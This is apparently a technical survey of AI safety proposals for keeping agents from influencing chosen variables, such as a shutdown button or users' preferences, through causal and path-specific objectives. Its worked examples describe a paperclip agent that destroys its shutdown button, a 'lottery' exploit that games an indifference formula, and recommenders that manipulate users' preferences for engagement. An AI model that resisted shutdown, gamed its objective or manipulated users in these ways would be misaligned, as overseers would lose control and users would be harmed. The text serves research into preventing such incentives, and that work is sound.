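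The rule can be described as a game between two copies of the agent, in which each copy receives the utility of its own action combined with the $B$ that the other copy's action produced. A distribution is optimal under the rule exactly when both copies playing it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing strategy alone. An ordinary maximiser acts instead like the leader in a Stackelberg game, who moves first and anticipates the response. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, draw the same contrast between a stable model and one that minimises its loss after taking its own influence into account.

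Although a solution exists, there is no guarantee that anyone can find it. Taylor and Olah expect the computation to be hard in practice, and suggest Nash equilibrium solvers or a "reflective oracle". Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) defined this idealised device in *Reflective Oracles* to answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. If a program asks what it is about to output and then outputs the opposite, the oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, much as the agent does in the XOR game. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that, once predictions influence the data strongly enough, finding a single stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. They think an efficient algorithm is unlikely.

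An agent may not find it by trial and error either. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners in environments that respond to the learner's policy as well as to its individual actions. In this setting there is always a "ratifiable" policy, one that is a best reply given the environment's response to it, but in some cases a reinforcement learning agent normally cannot converge to it.

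### Four things to do about a shutdown button

Taylor and Olah illustrate the rule with an agent that makes paperclips and has a shutdown button. The agent has four actions, and $B$ is whether anyone presses the button. The utility function rewards paperclips if nobody presses it and shutting down if somebody does.

| Action | Is the button pressed? | Utility with the button unpressed | Utility with the button pressed |
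|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes, by people | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

The four actions really earn 0, 5, 0 and 9, so an ordinary maximiser destroys the button.

Under the rule, the agent gains nothing by destroying the button, because with the button held unpressed, 10 paperclips are better than 9. It gains nothing by pressing the button either, because with the button held down, shutting down immediately earns 10 instead of 5. But neither of the remaining actions is a solution by itself. If the agent always shuts down, nobody presses the button, so making paperclips would have scored higher. If it always makes paperclips, people press the button, so shutting down would have scored higher. Let $p$ be the probability of a press. Shutting down scores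 $10p$ and making paperclips scores $10(1-p)$. These are equal at $p = 1/2$, so the solution is to do each half the time, for a score of 5.

The agent now leaves the button alone, as intended, but its real utility is always 0. Half the time it shuts down although nobody has asked it to, and the other half it makes paperclips, which leads people to press the button.

### Ten steps

Over several steps, the agent can also watch the button and react to it. The post's longer game has ten steps, and at each one the agent can make a paperclip, press the button, destroy it, or shut down for good. People press the button once the agent has made 8 paperclips, unless the agent has already destroyed it. The utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and the number of steps the agent spends shut down if somebody does. The rule stays the same, except that $d$ becomes a distribution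 over whole policies and $B$ records the button at every step.

An ordinary maximiser can score 9, either by destroying the button and making 9 paperclips or by pressing the button and then shutting down. Under the rule, both plans waste a step. As before, no single policy works, so Taylor and Olah proposed a mixture in which the agent makes 7 paperclips half the time and 8 the other half, and then shuts down. People press the button half the time, and the mixture scores 5.

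The policy was not a best reply to itself. A commenter noticed that the agent could make 8 paperclips and then look at the button. If somebody has pressed it, the agent shuts down for the last two steps and gets a payoff of 2; if not, it makes two more paperclips and gets 10, for an average of 6.

Further discussion in the comments led to a mixture that does work. Let $p$ again be the probability that people press the button, which they can do only after the eighth paperclip. Two policies matter:

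- Shutting down at once scores 10 if there is a press and 0 if there isn't, which averages $10p$.
- Making paperclips until somebody presses the button scores 2 if there is a press and 10 if there isn't, which averages $2p + 10(1-p) = 10 - 8p$.

The two policies score equally at $p = 5/9$, and every other policy scores less at that probability. The agent's own policy must also produce this probability, so the agent makes paperclips with probability 5/9 and shuts down at once with probability 4/9.

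This mixture scores 50/9, or about 5.6. In reality, the paperclip policy always leads to a press and earns 2, while shutting down at once never does and earns 0, so the real average is 10/9, or about 1.1. Eight-ninths of the mixture's score comes from two combinations that never occur, in which the agent shuts down at once and people press the button anyway, or the agent makes all 10 paperclips and nobody presses it.

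The score therefore does not predict how well the agent will do, so designers could not use it to decide whether the agent is worth running. The agent also gives up a real score of 7, which it could earn by making 7 paperclips and stopping, without touching the button. But its only reason to stop at 7 would be to keep people from pressing the button, which is an effect through the channel. With the button held unpressed, the agent has no reason to stop before 10.

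These games are unusually difficult cases for the rule, because people respond to each action in exactly the way that makes it the wrong choice. Most real shutdown buttons would depend on much more than the agent's latest action. But the rule can also fail when the agent has no influence over the button.

### Ignoring the warning signs

Another game from the comments begins with a fair coin toss. The agent sees the result and makes either a paperclip or a staple. Then somebody presses the button if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip earns $\alpha$ if the button is pressed, a staple earns $\beta$ if it isn't, and anything else earns 0. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails. An ordinary maximiser would do this and have no reason to tamper with anything.

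Under the rule, the value of $B$ comes from a separate run with its own coin toss, so the coin the agent sees is no evidence about the button. Whichever way that coin fell, a paperclip scores $\alpha/2$ on average and a staple $\beta/2$. If $\alpha$ is 3 and $\beta$ is 2, the agent always makes paperclips and earns 1.5 on average, while following the coin would earn 2.5.

The same blindness could cost the agent money. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, a follow-up to the post, points out that an agent which treats the button as unrelated to people's intention to press it will accept bets that make sense only if the two are unrelated. In the coin game, it would see heads and still bet at even odds or better that nobody was going to press the button.

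One participant replied that this is the intended behaviour. The agent should ignore the coin because the coin matters only through the button, and the designers asked the agent to ignore what happens through the button. The objector wanted more from a solution to the shutdown problem. People might visibly reach for the button several turns before they press it, perhaps because lightning has struck the machine or it has started to make too many paperclips. The objector thought a well-built agent would take this as a sign that its goal was probably wrong and begin a safe shutdown at once, but would still not try to influence the press.

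The two sides have different goals, and *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) names two that are close to theirs. The objector wants a reward that depends on an event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate the event's probability. The reply is closer to what the paper calls "effective disbelief", in which an agent behaves as if some event could never happen. The match is loose, because Taylor and Olah's agent expects that somebody may press the button but believes that nothing it sees or does has any bearing on whether they will.

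The objector has the better case if the aim is only to remove the agent's reasons for influencing the button. The coin is not one of the agent's actions, and responding to it influences nobody. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective would achieve this aim and still let the agent respond to the coin, because it uses the same noise in both passes through the model. If the coin lands heads, somebody presses the button under any baseline action, so the agent makes a paperclip. Taylor and Olah's agent ignores the coin because the second draw is independent, not because the baseline is the agent's own policy.

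The advantage of the independent draw is that it needs only the distribution of $B$ under each action and the distribution of outcomes under each combination of action and $B$, and experiments could in principle supply both. Keeping the noise the same requires a nested counterfactual, which experiments cannot always settle. Another possible repair is to let the agent revise its odds on the button as evidence comes in, though a commenter on *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* warns that such an agent might prefer to rewrite itself to keep its earlier odds.

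## Setting a baseline and estimating it from data

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, answered Taylor and Olah with a simpler proposal in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. The designers choose a fixed baseline distribution for the ignored variable in advance, and this baseline does not have to match the agent's own behaviour.

Let $a$ be the action, $b$ the value of the variable to ignore, $c$ the outcome and $e$ the evidence so far. An ordinary maximiser picks the action with the highest value of

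$$\sum_{b,c} U(c)\,P(c \mid b,a,e)\,P(b \mid a,e).$$

Armstrong replaces the last factor with $P(b \mid e)$, which does not contain $a$. Because $b$ does depend on the action, $P(b \mid e)$ has a definite value only if somebody assumes how likely each action is. The rule therefore uses two distributions over actions, the one the agent optimises and the assumed one, which nobody optimises. Taylor and Olah require the two to be equal. Armstrong suspected that his version might behave oddly because the assumed distribution need not be natural.

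### False beliefs about the button

Taylor objected that if the assumed actions are unlike the agent's real ones, $P(b \mid e)$ is a poor guide to real life. The shutdown game with four actions illustrates the problem. Suppose the designers assume that the agent shuts down immediately, so nobody presses the button. With the button unpressed, making 10 paperclips scores highest, so the agent makes them. People then press the button, and the agent earns 0 instead of the 10 it expected. If the designers instead assume that the agent makes paperclips, the agent expects a press and shuts down immediately. Nobody presses the button, and the agent earns 0 again. In both cases, the agent's belief about the button would have been true if it had followed the baseline, but the belief gave it a reason to act differently.

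One reply in the discussion proposed to keep the belief up to date. After $n$ steps, with evidence $e_n$ that includes everything the agent has done and seen, it would choose the action that maximises

$$\sum_{b,c} U(c)\,P(c \mid b,a,e_n)\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a'} P(b \mid a',e_n),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions. The agent then conditions correctly on all its past actions and ignores only the effect of the one it is considering. In the ten-step game, an agent that has made seven paperclips sees no connection between the eighth and a press. Once it has made the eighth, that paperclip is part of its evidence, so it expects a press and looks at the button.

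Taylor liked the idea of using the evidence but pointed out that the formula needs an assumed policy for the rest of the game, since later actions also affect the button. She also worried that the agent would have a reason to stop its future self from changing the odds in response to new evidence. At each step, the agent treats the button as a draw from its current odds, independent of what it will do, so it would see a later change to those odds as a mistake. Another suggestion was to take the fixed distribution from a well-calibrated predictor of the agent, perhaps a separate AI system that only answers questions.

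### The lottery

Three years later, a commenter raised a different objection, which he called an "infinite improbability drive". The agent enters a lottery and arranges for the button to be pressed if it loses. The probability it assigns to the button being pressed stays where the designers set it, but the agent now expects much better outcomes.

To see how, suppose the fixed odds of a press are one half. Paperclips count if the button is unpressed, and shutting down counts if it is pressed. The agent has two plans:

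- **Work.** The agent makes 10 paperclips if nobody presses the button and shuts down for 10 points if somebody does.
- **Gamble.** The agent buys a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000 paperclips, and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. If the button is pressed, the agent shuts down, but the detour has cost it a point, so it earns 9.

The true value of working is 10, and that of gambling is about 9. Armstrong's formula scores working correctly. For the gamble, it uses $P(c \mid b,a,e)$, the probability of each outcome given the state of the button. If the agent has built the device and the button is unpressed, the ticket must have won, so the formula values this case at 1,000. It values the pressed case at 9. The fixed odds weight the two cases equally, so the gamble scores 504.5 and the agent chooses it. The inflated value of the unpressed case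 is enough to cause this, although the commenter wrote that the outcomes would look great in both cases.

The exploit depends on conditioning. If the formula instead uses $P(c \mid do(a), do(b))$, it sets the button by intervention, so the button's state is no longer evidence about the ticket. If the button is unpressed, the agent then has a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 paperclips, worth 0.001 on average. If it is pressed, the outcome is still worth 9. The gamble scores about 4.5, compared with 10 for working, so the agent works.

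Armstrong also described his proposal as cutting the link between the action and the variable in the causal network. This gives the same result as his formula only if nothing besides the action influences both the button and the outcome, but the lottery draw influences both. The lottery does not work against Taylor and Olah's rule, which already contains $do(B)$, or against a path-specific objective, because both set the variable instead of conditioning on it.

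However, intervening does not correct the odds. Suppose the agent is about to do something that will certainly make people press the button, and somebody offers it a contract that pays 100 paperclips if nobody presses it. With fixed odds of one half, the agent values the contract at 50 paperclips, although it is worthless. The designers must still choose a sensible distribution after removing the lottery exploit.

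### Three ways to fill in the variable

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose $\bar z$, the value that replaces the delicate variable $n$ steps after the present step $t$. As before, $z_t$ is the delicate part of the present state and $s_t$ is the rest.

A **policy baseline** simulates a policy $\bar\pi$ that the designers trust. Let $q_k(s,z)$ be the probability that the simulation is in state $(s,z)$ after $k$ steps. At $k=0$ it is certain to be in the present state, and each further step follows from the one before:

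$$q_{k+1}(s',z')=\sum_{s,z,a} q_k(s,z)\;\bar\pi(a \mid s,z)\;P(s',z' \mid s,z,a).$$

The sum covers every state the simulation could be in and every action the trusted policy could take there. After $n$ steps, the designers draw $\bar z$ from the distribution of $z$ under $q_n$. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a model of the whole system good enough to predict what would have happened under a different policy.

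A **state baseline** skips the simulation and assumes a rule $\hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t,s_t)$ for how the variable usually changes, so the designers don't need to know what causes the changes. A **fixed baseline** sets $\bar z = z_t$, the variable's present value. It requires only a measurement and suits variables that change little on their own. If the designers instead used the agent's real policy and the real dynamics, $\bar z$ would respond to the agent's actions and they would recover the ordinary objective.

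A two-step version of the recommender shows how the choice matters. The recommender schedules two posts at once, one for today and one for tomorrow, with the same click rates as before. Users click according to their current opinion, and opinions change only overnight. Everybody is moderate today. An inflaming post today makes everybody extreme by tomorrow. After a calm post, the news still makes one user in ten extreme.

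An ordinary maximiser schedules two inflaming posts and gets 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 clicks per user. Under any of the baselines, tomorrow's opinions are the same whatever the agent shows today, so it compares today's posts by today's clicks alone and picks the calm one, at 0.5 against 0.4. The baseline decides only which opinions it prepares for tomorrow:

| Baseline | Users assumed extreme tomorrow | Score of a calm post tomorrow | Score of an inflaming post tomorrow |
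|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: always calm | 10% | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Policy: random posts | 55% | 0.39 | 0.675 |
| State: a rule that 20% turn extreme | 20% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Fixed: today's opinions | 0% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With the always-calm policy as baseline, the forecast is correct and the agent schedules a second calm post. The state baseline here uses a rule that doubles the true drift, perhaps because the drift was measured during an election. The agent therefore schedules an inflaming post for an audience that is still nine-tenths moderate, and gets 0.45 clicks instead of 0.48. The fixed baseline ignores the drift but happens to lead to the right choice. If the news turned three users in ten extreme, the fixed baseline would still lead to a calm post, which would get 0.44 clicks, while an inflaming post would get 0.55.

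The random policy does worst because random posts influence people too, even though choosing posts at random sounds neutral. It inflames half the users today, so an agent that takes it as the baseline prepares for a largely extreme audience that doesn't exist.

All three methods also simplify the path-specific objective, whose definition keeps the noise the same. They choose $\bar z$ separately, so it does not reflect any event tomorrow that affects both a user's opinion and her clicking, much as Taylor and Olah's rule does not account for the coin.

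A frozen value can mislead even when it doesn't depend on a forecast. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines agents that judge everything by a person's initial preferences. In one example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that scores by his initial preferences persuades him to become a poet and then keeps encouraging him, although by his new preferences every step of this is worth −10. The assistant gains nothing from the change in Derek's preferences, which results from giving him what his old preferences favoured.

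Freezing a user's preferences can also lock him into them. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences, the best policy by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to draw him back if he loses interest. Recording his preferences again at intervals may not help, since a person who has been kept in that state will ask to stay in it.

### A recommender with all three baselines

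Farquhar and colleagues also tested the baselines in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and users grow more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. The experiment treats preferences as delicate but allows the recommender to influence loyalty. Many copies of the recommender train in parallel, and every ten steps the best copies replace the worst. This selection favours copies whose users have become easy to predict.

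To remove the incentive, they computed the scores used for selection with baseline preferences instead of real ones. The fixed baseline used the users' starting preferences, and the policy baseline used preferences simulated under random recommendations. For the state baseline, they assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grew slightly stronger at each step.

Over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slowing it slightly more. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. The test therefore gives little reason to run a full simulation where a cruder baseline is available. Preferences drifted somewhat even under random recommendations, so the policy baseline also moved over time.

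### Two conditions on any baseline

Whichever method the designers use, $\bar z$ must not depend on anything downstream of the agent's current action. Suppose they survey users tomorrow morning and set $\bar z$ to the opinions they find. The edited model then contains a path from today's post through the real opinion and the survey to tomorrow's click, so by the graphical test it again admits an instrumental control incentive on opinion. An inflaming post today makes the surveyed opinions extreme, so two inflaming posts score 1.3 and the agent schedules them. A survey from this morning is safe because no post the agent chooses now can change its result. The same problem can arise less visibly if engineers refit the drift rule every night on that day's logs, since today's post then affects the rule.

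The replacement value should also not depend on the policy being trained, because standard convergence proofs for reinforcement learning assume that the rewards and dynamics stay fixed while the policy improves. If $\bar z$ depends on the policy, each improvement to the policy changes the objective. In the game where an antagonist copies the agent's output, the agent could keep switching between 0 and 1 forever. Taylor and Olah deliberately make the replacement value depend on the policy, so their rule's solution is a fixed point that ordinary training may never reach.

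A trusted policy that is already running on a live platform can break both conditions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a 2026 field study, considers a temporary campaign that shows users content the existing recommender would have served less often. Users' reactions become new data about their preferences, so a recommender that keeps learning from its data behaves differently after the campaign. If the trusted policy keeps learning from users whom the new agent has influenced, it no longer provides an independent baseline. The designers would have to freeze a copy of it before the new agent influences users.

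### What users would have preferred

A policy baseline for opinions and preferences requires knowing how people would have changed under a recommender they never used. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to learn this from records that platforms already keep.

Carroll and colleagues first needed a trusted policy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines the natural evolution of preferences as what happens under a policy of inaction, but it is unclear what inaction would mean for a recommender, which has to show something. Carroll and colleagues describe an ideal user who has access to all content, can process it, and fully controls how her own preferences develop. No such users exist, so the researchers instead used a recommender that shows a random selection of content,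 and called the resulting changes natural preference shifts.

In their model, a user sees a list of items at each step and picks one. The vector $u_t$ represents her preferences, the vector $x$ represents an item, and the item's value to her is $u_t^\top x$. Nobody knows how her preferences change between steps, and the platform sees only the lists and her choices.

The main assumption is that the designers know how preferences lead to choices. In the experiments, the probability that a user picks an item is proportional to the item's share of the list times $e^{\beta x^\top u_t}$, where a larger $\beta$ means she follows her preferences more consistently. Some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid, because the same change in behaviour could come from a change in what people like or in how they choose. Earlier work also assumed that the designers know how preferences change. Even when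 the choice rule is known, two different guesses about a user's preferences may predict exactly the same choices.

The rule makes it possible to train a neural network without ever showing it a preference. The network reads a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over her current preferences. The choice rule turns this into a prediction of her next choice, and the error in that prediction trains the network. Estimating her natural preferences then takes three steps:

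1. One network works backwards from her later choices to her preferences when she joined.
2. Another starts from that estimate and simulates her with the random recommender. It predicts her preferences, draws a list, simulates a choice, adds both to her history and repeats.
3. The procedure averages over many such simulations.

The first step is necessary because earlier recommendations have already influenced everyone in the data, so a forecast that began from today's preferences would count that influence as natural. But the step recovers only what the user liked at the start and loses anything else that shaped her later, such as what she expected the platform to show her.

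### The simulated test

Researchers cannot observe a real person's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and a user values an item more the closer its direction is to her own. The users start at around 130 degrees and gradually adopt preferences that suit what they expect to be shown. They choose most consistently when their preferences are at around 270 degrees, with a smaller peak in consistency at 80. Consistent users generate more engagement, so a recommender that plans ahead can increase engagement by moving users to 270. Carroll and colleagues built in this incentive deliberately, and some real platforms may not have it.

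The networks learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each. They predicted users' current preferences about as well as an ideal method given the true dynamics. This held when the assumed choice rule was moderately wrong, but larger errors made the results worse. The networks also reproduced how 1,000 users' preferences would drift under the random recommender, mostly towards 80 degrees. They were somewhat less accurate at predicting what particular users would have preferred under a different recommender.

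The training data made this estimation easier than it might be in practice. Half the histories came from a recommender that showed the random recommender's even mix 80% of the time, so the networks were trained on data close to the baseline they had to estimate.

*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) compares two ways of using an estimate of the user's natural preferences in an objective. An impact measure penalises the distance between the user's actual preferences and the natural ones, so the agent tries to avoid changing the actual preferences. A path-specific objective scores the agent's actions by the natural preferences, so the agent doesn't try to change the actual ones.

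The objective in the 2022 experiments is closer to an impact measure. Let $R$ be the total value of a user's choices by her actual preferences, $R_0$ the value of the same choices by her initial preferences, and $R_{nat}$ their value by her natural preferences. The penalties are the gaps $R - R_0$ and $R - R_{nat}$, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$:

$$R-\nu_1(R-R_0)-\nu_2(R-R_{nat})=(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)R+\nu_1R_0+\nu_2R_{nat}.$$

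The experiments set both weights to one third, so the three terms count equally. The term $R$ still rewards the agent for moving users to where engagement is high. Even $R_{nat}$ does not completely remove the path, because the user chooses items using her actual preferences. If these move far from her natural preferences, she picks items that score badly under the natural ones, so the agent has a reason to keep her preferences near the baseline.

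Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders with long-term planning, both with and without the penalties. Some learned directly from the simulated users, and others only from the networks' model of those users, as a real company might prefer to do for safety. The figures are totals over ten steps:

| Recommender | Value by actual preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Networks' estimate of the value by natural preferences |
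|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| Penalty, trained on users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| No penalty, trained on the model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 1.48 |
| Penalty, trained on the model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 4.41 |

Without a penalty, users ended up choosing things that, on balance, they would have disliked if the recommender had shown them the random mix instead. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30% for the recommender trained on users and 14% for the one trained on the model. A recommender is expected to do well on the measures it was trained to improve, so the more useful result is that training on the learned model worked almost as well as training on users. The three measures summed to 15.52 for the model-trained recommender, compared with 16.05 for the user-trained one.

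In the last column, however, the networks estimated a positive value by natural preferences for both recommenders without a penalty, when the true value was negative. These were the largest errors, and they made the most manipulative recommenders look better than they were. The penalised recommenders still ranked above the others, so a company could use the estimates to choose between candidates. But a good score would be weak evidence that a recommender leaves its users' preferences alone.

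### From simulated users to real logs

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, estimates which titles the recommender would have shown in place of the ones it did show. The estimates from its two methods matched the changes observed in an experiment with $R^2$ values of 0.62 and 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect fit. They provide one part of a policy baseline, the feed that people would have seen, but do not show how months of that feed would have changed their tastes.

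Other papers use "counterfactual" for a different problem. *BPL* (2025) aims to recover a user's "true preference", meaning whatever would predict her rating of every item, including those the system never showed her. Its counterfactual test uses ratings of randomly shown items, which removes the bias in what people got to see but takes their present tastes as given. *GenCAR* (2026) constructs the choices a user would make in a changed environment while holding a learned "stable preference" constant. This helps recommend items when conditions change, but it assumes there is no preference drift, which a natural baseline has to estimate.

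*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes that when a recommender chooses partly at random, it should log a specific alternative to the item it showed and the relative probability of the two. Analysts can then estimate the effect of showing one item instead of the other without some of the strong assumptions that earlier methods needed.

A baseline for preferences, however, concerns long sequences of items. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that logs can be reweighted to evaluate a new policy only if the old policy sometimes took the actions that the new one would take, because reweighting cannot recover outcomes that nobody observed. This condition is much harder to meet over many steps. If a platform shows a calm post one time in ten, independently each time, only one user in ten billion will see ten calm posts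 in a row. A model like that of Carroll and colleagues therefore has to extrapolate from shorter or more mixed histories. A platform could instead assign a group of users to the trusted recommender for several months. To the extent that preferences can be measured, this would show how they drift on average under the baseline, but not what any particular user outside the group would have come to prefer.

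## When the effect along chosen paths can be computed

A path-specific score combines what a user would think after one post with how she would respond to another. Two ordinary experiments can determine this score for a single decision, but experiments usually can't determine it over several steps, even if the designers could run every possible experiment on an unlimited number of users.

A quantity is identifiable if the available data or experiments determine its value, given the stated causal assumptions. In the two-post recommender, the score of the inflaming post $d$ against the calm baseline $\bar d$ is

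$$\mathbb{E}[U_{d,\,O_{\bar d}}]=\sum_o \mathbb{E}[U\mid do(D=d,\,O=o)]\;P(O=o\mid do(D=\bar d)).$$

Suppose again that the news makes one user in ten extreme after a calm post. An experiment that shows every user calm posts can measure this 10%. A second experiment sets both the post and the user's opinion. In it, moderate users click on the inflaming post 40% of the time and extreme users 90% of the time. Weighting these rates by the shares of moderate and extreme users after a calm post gives the inflaming post a score of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45.

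Multiplying the two results is correct only if the noise behind the opinion is independent of the noise behind the click. Once the opinion is set, a user who would turn extreme after a calm post must be no more likely than anyone else to click on an inflaming one. No experiment can test this condition, because it links two worlds that never both occur. Carey notes that quantities of this kind have drawn criticism for this reason. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) likewise relies on independence across counterfactual worlds to identify nested counterfactuals.

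### The recanting witness

With more variables, even independent noise may not be enough to compute the effect along chosen paths. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows when it is. Its example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Everything except the headaches affects survival directly.

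Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. They remove the arrow from antibiotics to survival in the causal diagram and keep the rest. Pneumonia also affects survival directly, so the calculation needs two values of pneumonia for the same patient: the value with AZT for the direct path, and the value without AZT to determine her antibiotics. The same question about painkillers avoids this problem because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so the calculation needs only one value for headaches.

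In general, the effect is not identifiable if some variable $W$ between the action and the outcome meets three conditions:

- the action affects $W$ along a kept path;
- $W$ affects the outcome along a kept path;
- $W$ also affects the outcome along a cut path.

Avin and colleagues call a variable that meets all three conditions a recanting witness, because it takes one value on one path and a different value on the other, like a witness who changes their story. If there is no recanting witness and the noise terms are independent, experiments determine the effect. The action also takes two values, but it is not a recanting witness because the experimenter chooses both.

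They also proved that every identifiable path-specific effect equals one in which all the cut arrows start at the action. This is a problem for the many-step recommender, because its designers cut the arrows from the ordinary state to later opinions as well as the arrow from the post to the next opinion.

For example, the gripping post makes a user stay longer, and the length of her session is part of $S_1$, the ordinary state after the first action. The post affects $S_1$ along a kept arrow, and $S_1$ affects later clicks along kept arrows. $S_1$ also affects clicks through her next opinion, $Z_2$, but the designers have cut the arrow from $S_1$ to $Z_2$. So $S_1$ is a recanting witness. To score the post, the designers need to use her long session when computing the direct effect on clicks, and the session she would have had under the baseline when computing the effect on her opinion.

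Farquhar and colleagues cite the 2005 criterion but appear to reverse its condition, saying that the effect is unidentifiable when there is no such variable. They then give $S_1$ as an example of such a variable and conclude that effects beyond a single step are not identifiable. That conclusion is correct under the original criterion, which *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) also states.

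The designers could make the score identifiable by restoring the arrow from session length to opinion, but this would bring back the control incentive. They could instead cut the arrow from the post to session length, but the agent would then get no credit for anything it achieves through the ordinary state, so it would optimise only the immediate reward of each action.

### Two models that no experiment can separate

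A small example shows why more data would not help. A recommender shows either an article (the baseline) or a video. Let $S$ be 1 if the user stays for a long session and 0 if she leaves early. Long sessions change opinions and nothing else does, so $Z = S$. The outcome $Y$ is 1 when $S = Z$ and 0 otherwise. This rule is artificial, but it keeps the arithmetic short. The share of users who stay for a long session is one half after the article and one half after the video. The designers cut the arrow from $S$ to $Z$.

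Two models fit this description. In the first, the same users would stay for a long time whichever post they saw. In the second, the users who would stay after seeing the video are exactly those who would leave after seeing the article.

| Users | $S$ after the article | $S$ after the video | $Z$ at its article value | $Y$ for the video, given that $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, one half | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
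| First model, other half | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second model, one half | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second model, other half | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every experiment gives the same result in both models, but the path-specific score of the video is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. Whichever post the designers show, half the users stay long, $Z$ equals $S$, and $Y$ is 1. If they set $S$, then $Z$ takes the same value and $Y$ is 1. If they set $Z$, half the users have a matching $S$, whatever the post. If they set both, $Y$ depends only on whether the two settings match.

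Avin and colleagues proved their result with a similar pair of models, in which the outcome has a probability of 1 in one and 5/6 in the other. Their proof also isolates what the experiments leave out. With $a$ for the video and $\bar a$ for the article, the score is

$$\sum_{s,s',z}\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S=s,\,Z=z)]\;P(Z=z\mid do(S=s'))\;P(S_a=s,\,S_{\bar a}=s').$$

We can estimate the first two factors from experiments. The third is the probability that a user's session would be $s$ after the video and $s'$ after the article, but in an experiment we observe only one of these outcomes for each user.

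Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, trace this to the physical fact that a person can go through a given causal process only once under given conditions. Showing her the article after the video does not help, because the video may have changed her. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (2026), they proved that if nobody could sample a quantity directly, even with the most fine-grained experiments that are physically possible, then nobody can compute it from the results of such experiments without assuming something about the form of the functions.

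### Assuming how the two sessions are related

The designers can supply the third factor by assumption. They can, for example, treat a user's session after the video as independent of her session after the article, and multiply the two distributions. The video then scores 0.5, which is wrong in both models. Farquhar and colleagues mention that designers can assume counterfactual independence in simulated environments. This assumption is hard to believe for real people, since somebody with a free evening will probably stay longer whatever she sees. Independent noise terms don't imply it, because $S$ has the same noise term under both actions.

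An opposite assumption is that the action has the same effect on everybody. If the video lengthened every session by exactly ten minutes, we could calculate how long a session would have been without the video from its length with it. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear model of this kind makes the effect identifiable. The effect is also identifiable if the outcome is linear and the witness and the delicate variable do not interact, since only their averages then matter. The recommender violates this second condition whenever a long session is worth more with some opinions than with others.

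Monotonicity is a weaker assumption than a uniform effect. Here it would mean that nobody who would stay for the article would leave after the video. This rules out the second model in the two-model example, so the video scores 1. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, give monotonicity as an example of an assumption that can make such a joint distribution computable. An experiment could refute monotonicity by finding that fewer users stay for the video than for the article, but it could not confirm it. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) treats it as an assumption researchers make based on their knowledge of the subject, since no trial can measure how many people violate it.

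### Bounds

Designers who don't want to commit to one model can compute the range of scores that fit the data. In the two-model example the range is 0 to 1, which rules nothing out, but it narrows if long and short sessions are less evenly split. Suppose 20% of users stay long after the article and 30% after the video. If everyone who stays long after the article would also stay long after the video, $S$ is the same under both posts for 90% of users. If no user would stay long after both, $S$ is the same for 50%. The video's score therefore lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The monotonicity assumption would fix it at 0.9.

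Wide bounds compound over many steps. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) studied the related question of how to infer, from one observed sequence of actions and outcomes, what would have happened under different actions. In a three-state example, the bounds on two of the transition probabilities ran from 0 to 1. Adding two assumptions fixed these probabilities at 0.4 and 0.6. The first limits when a different action may change the observed outcome. The second is a form of monotonicity, under which observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual world.

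Lally and colleagues choose the policy whose reward is highest in the worst model that fits. The designers of a path-specific agent could similarly score each post by its lower bound. In the two-model example, the video would score 0 and the article 1, so the agent would show the article. This rule is cautious, but an agent that applies it everywhere will often fall back on the baseline.

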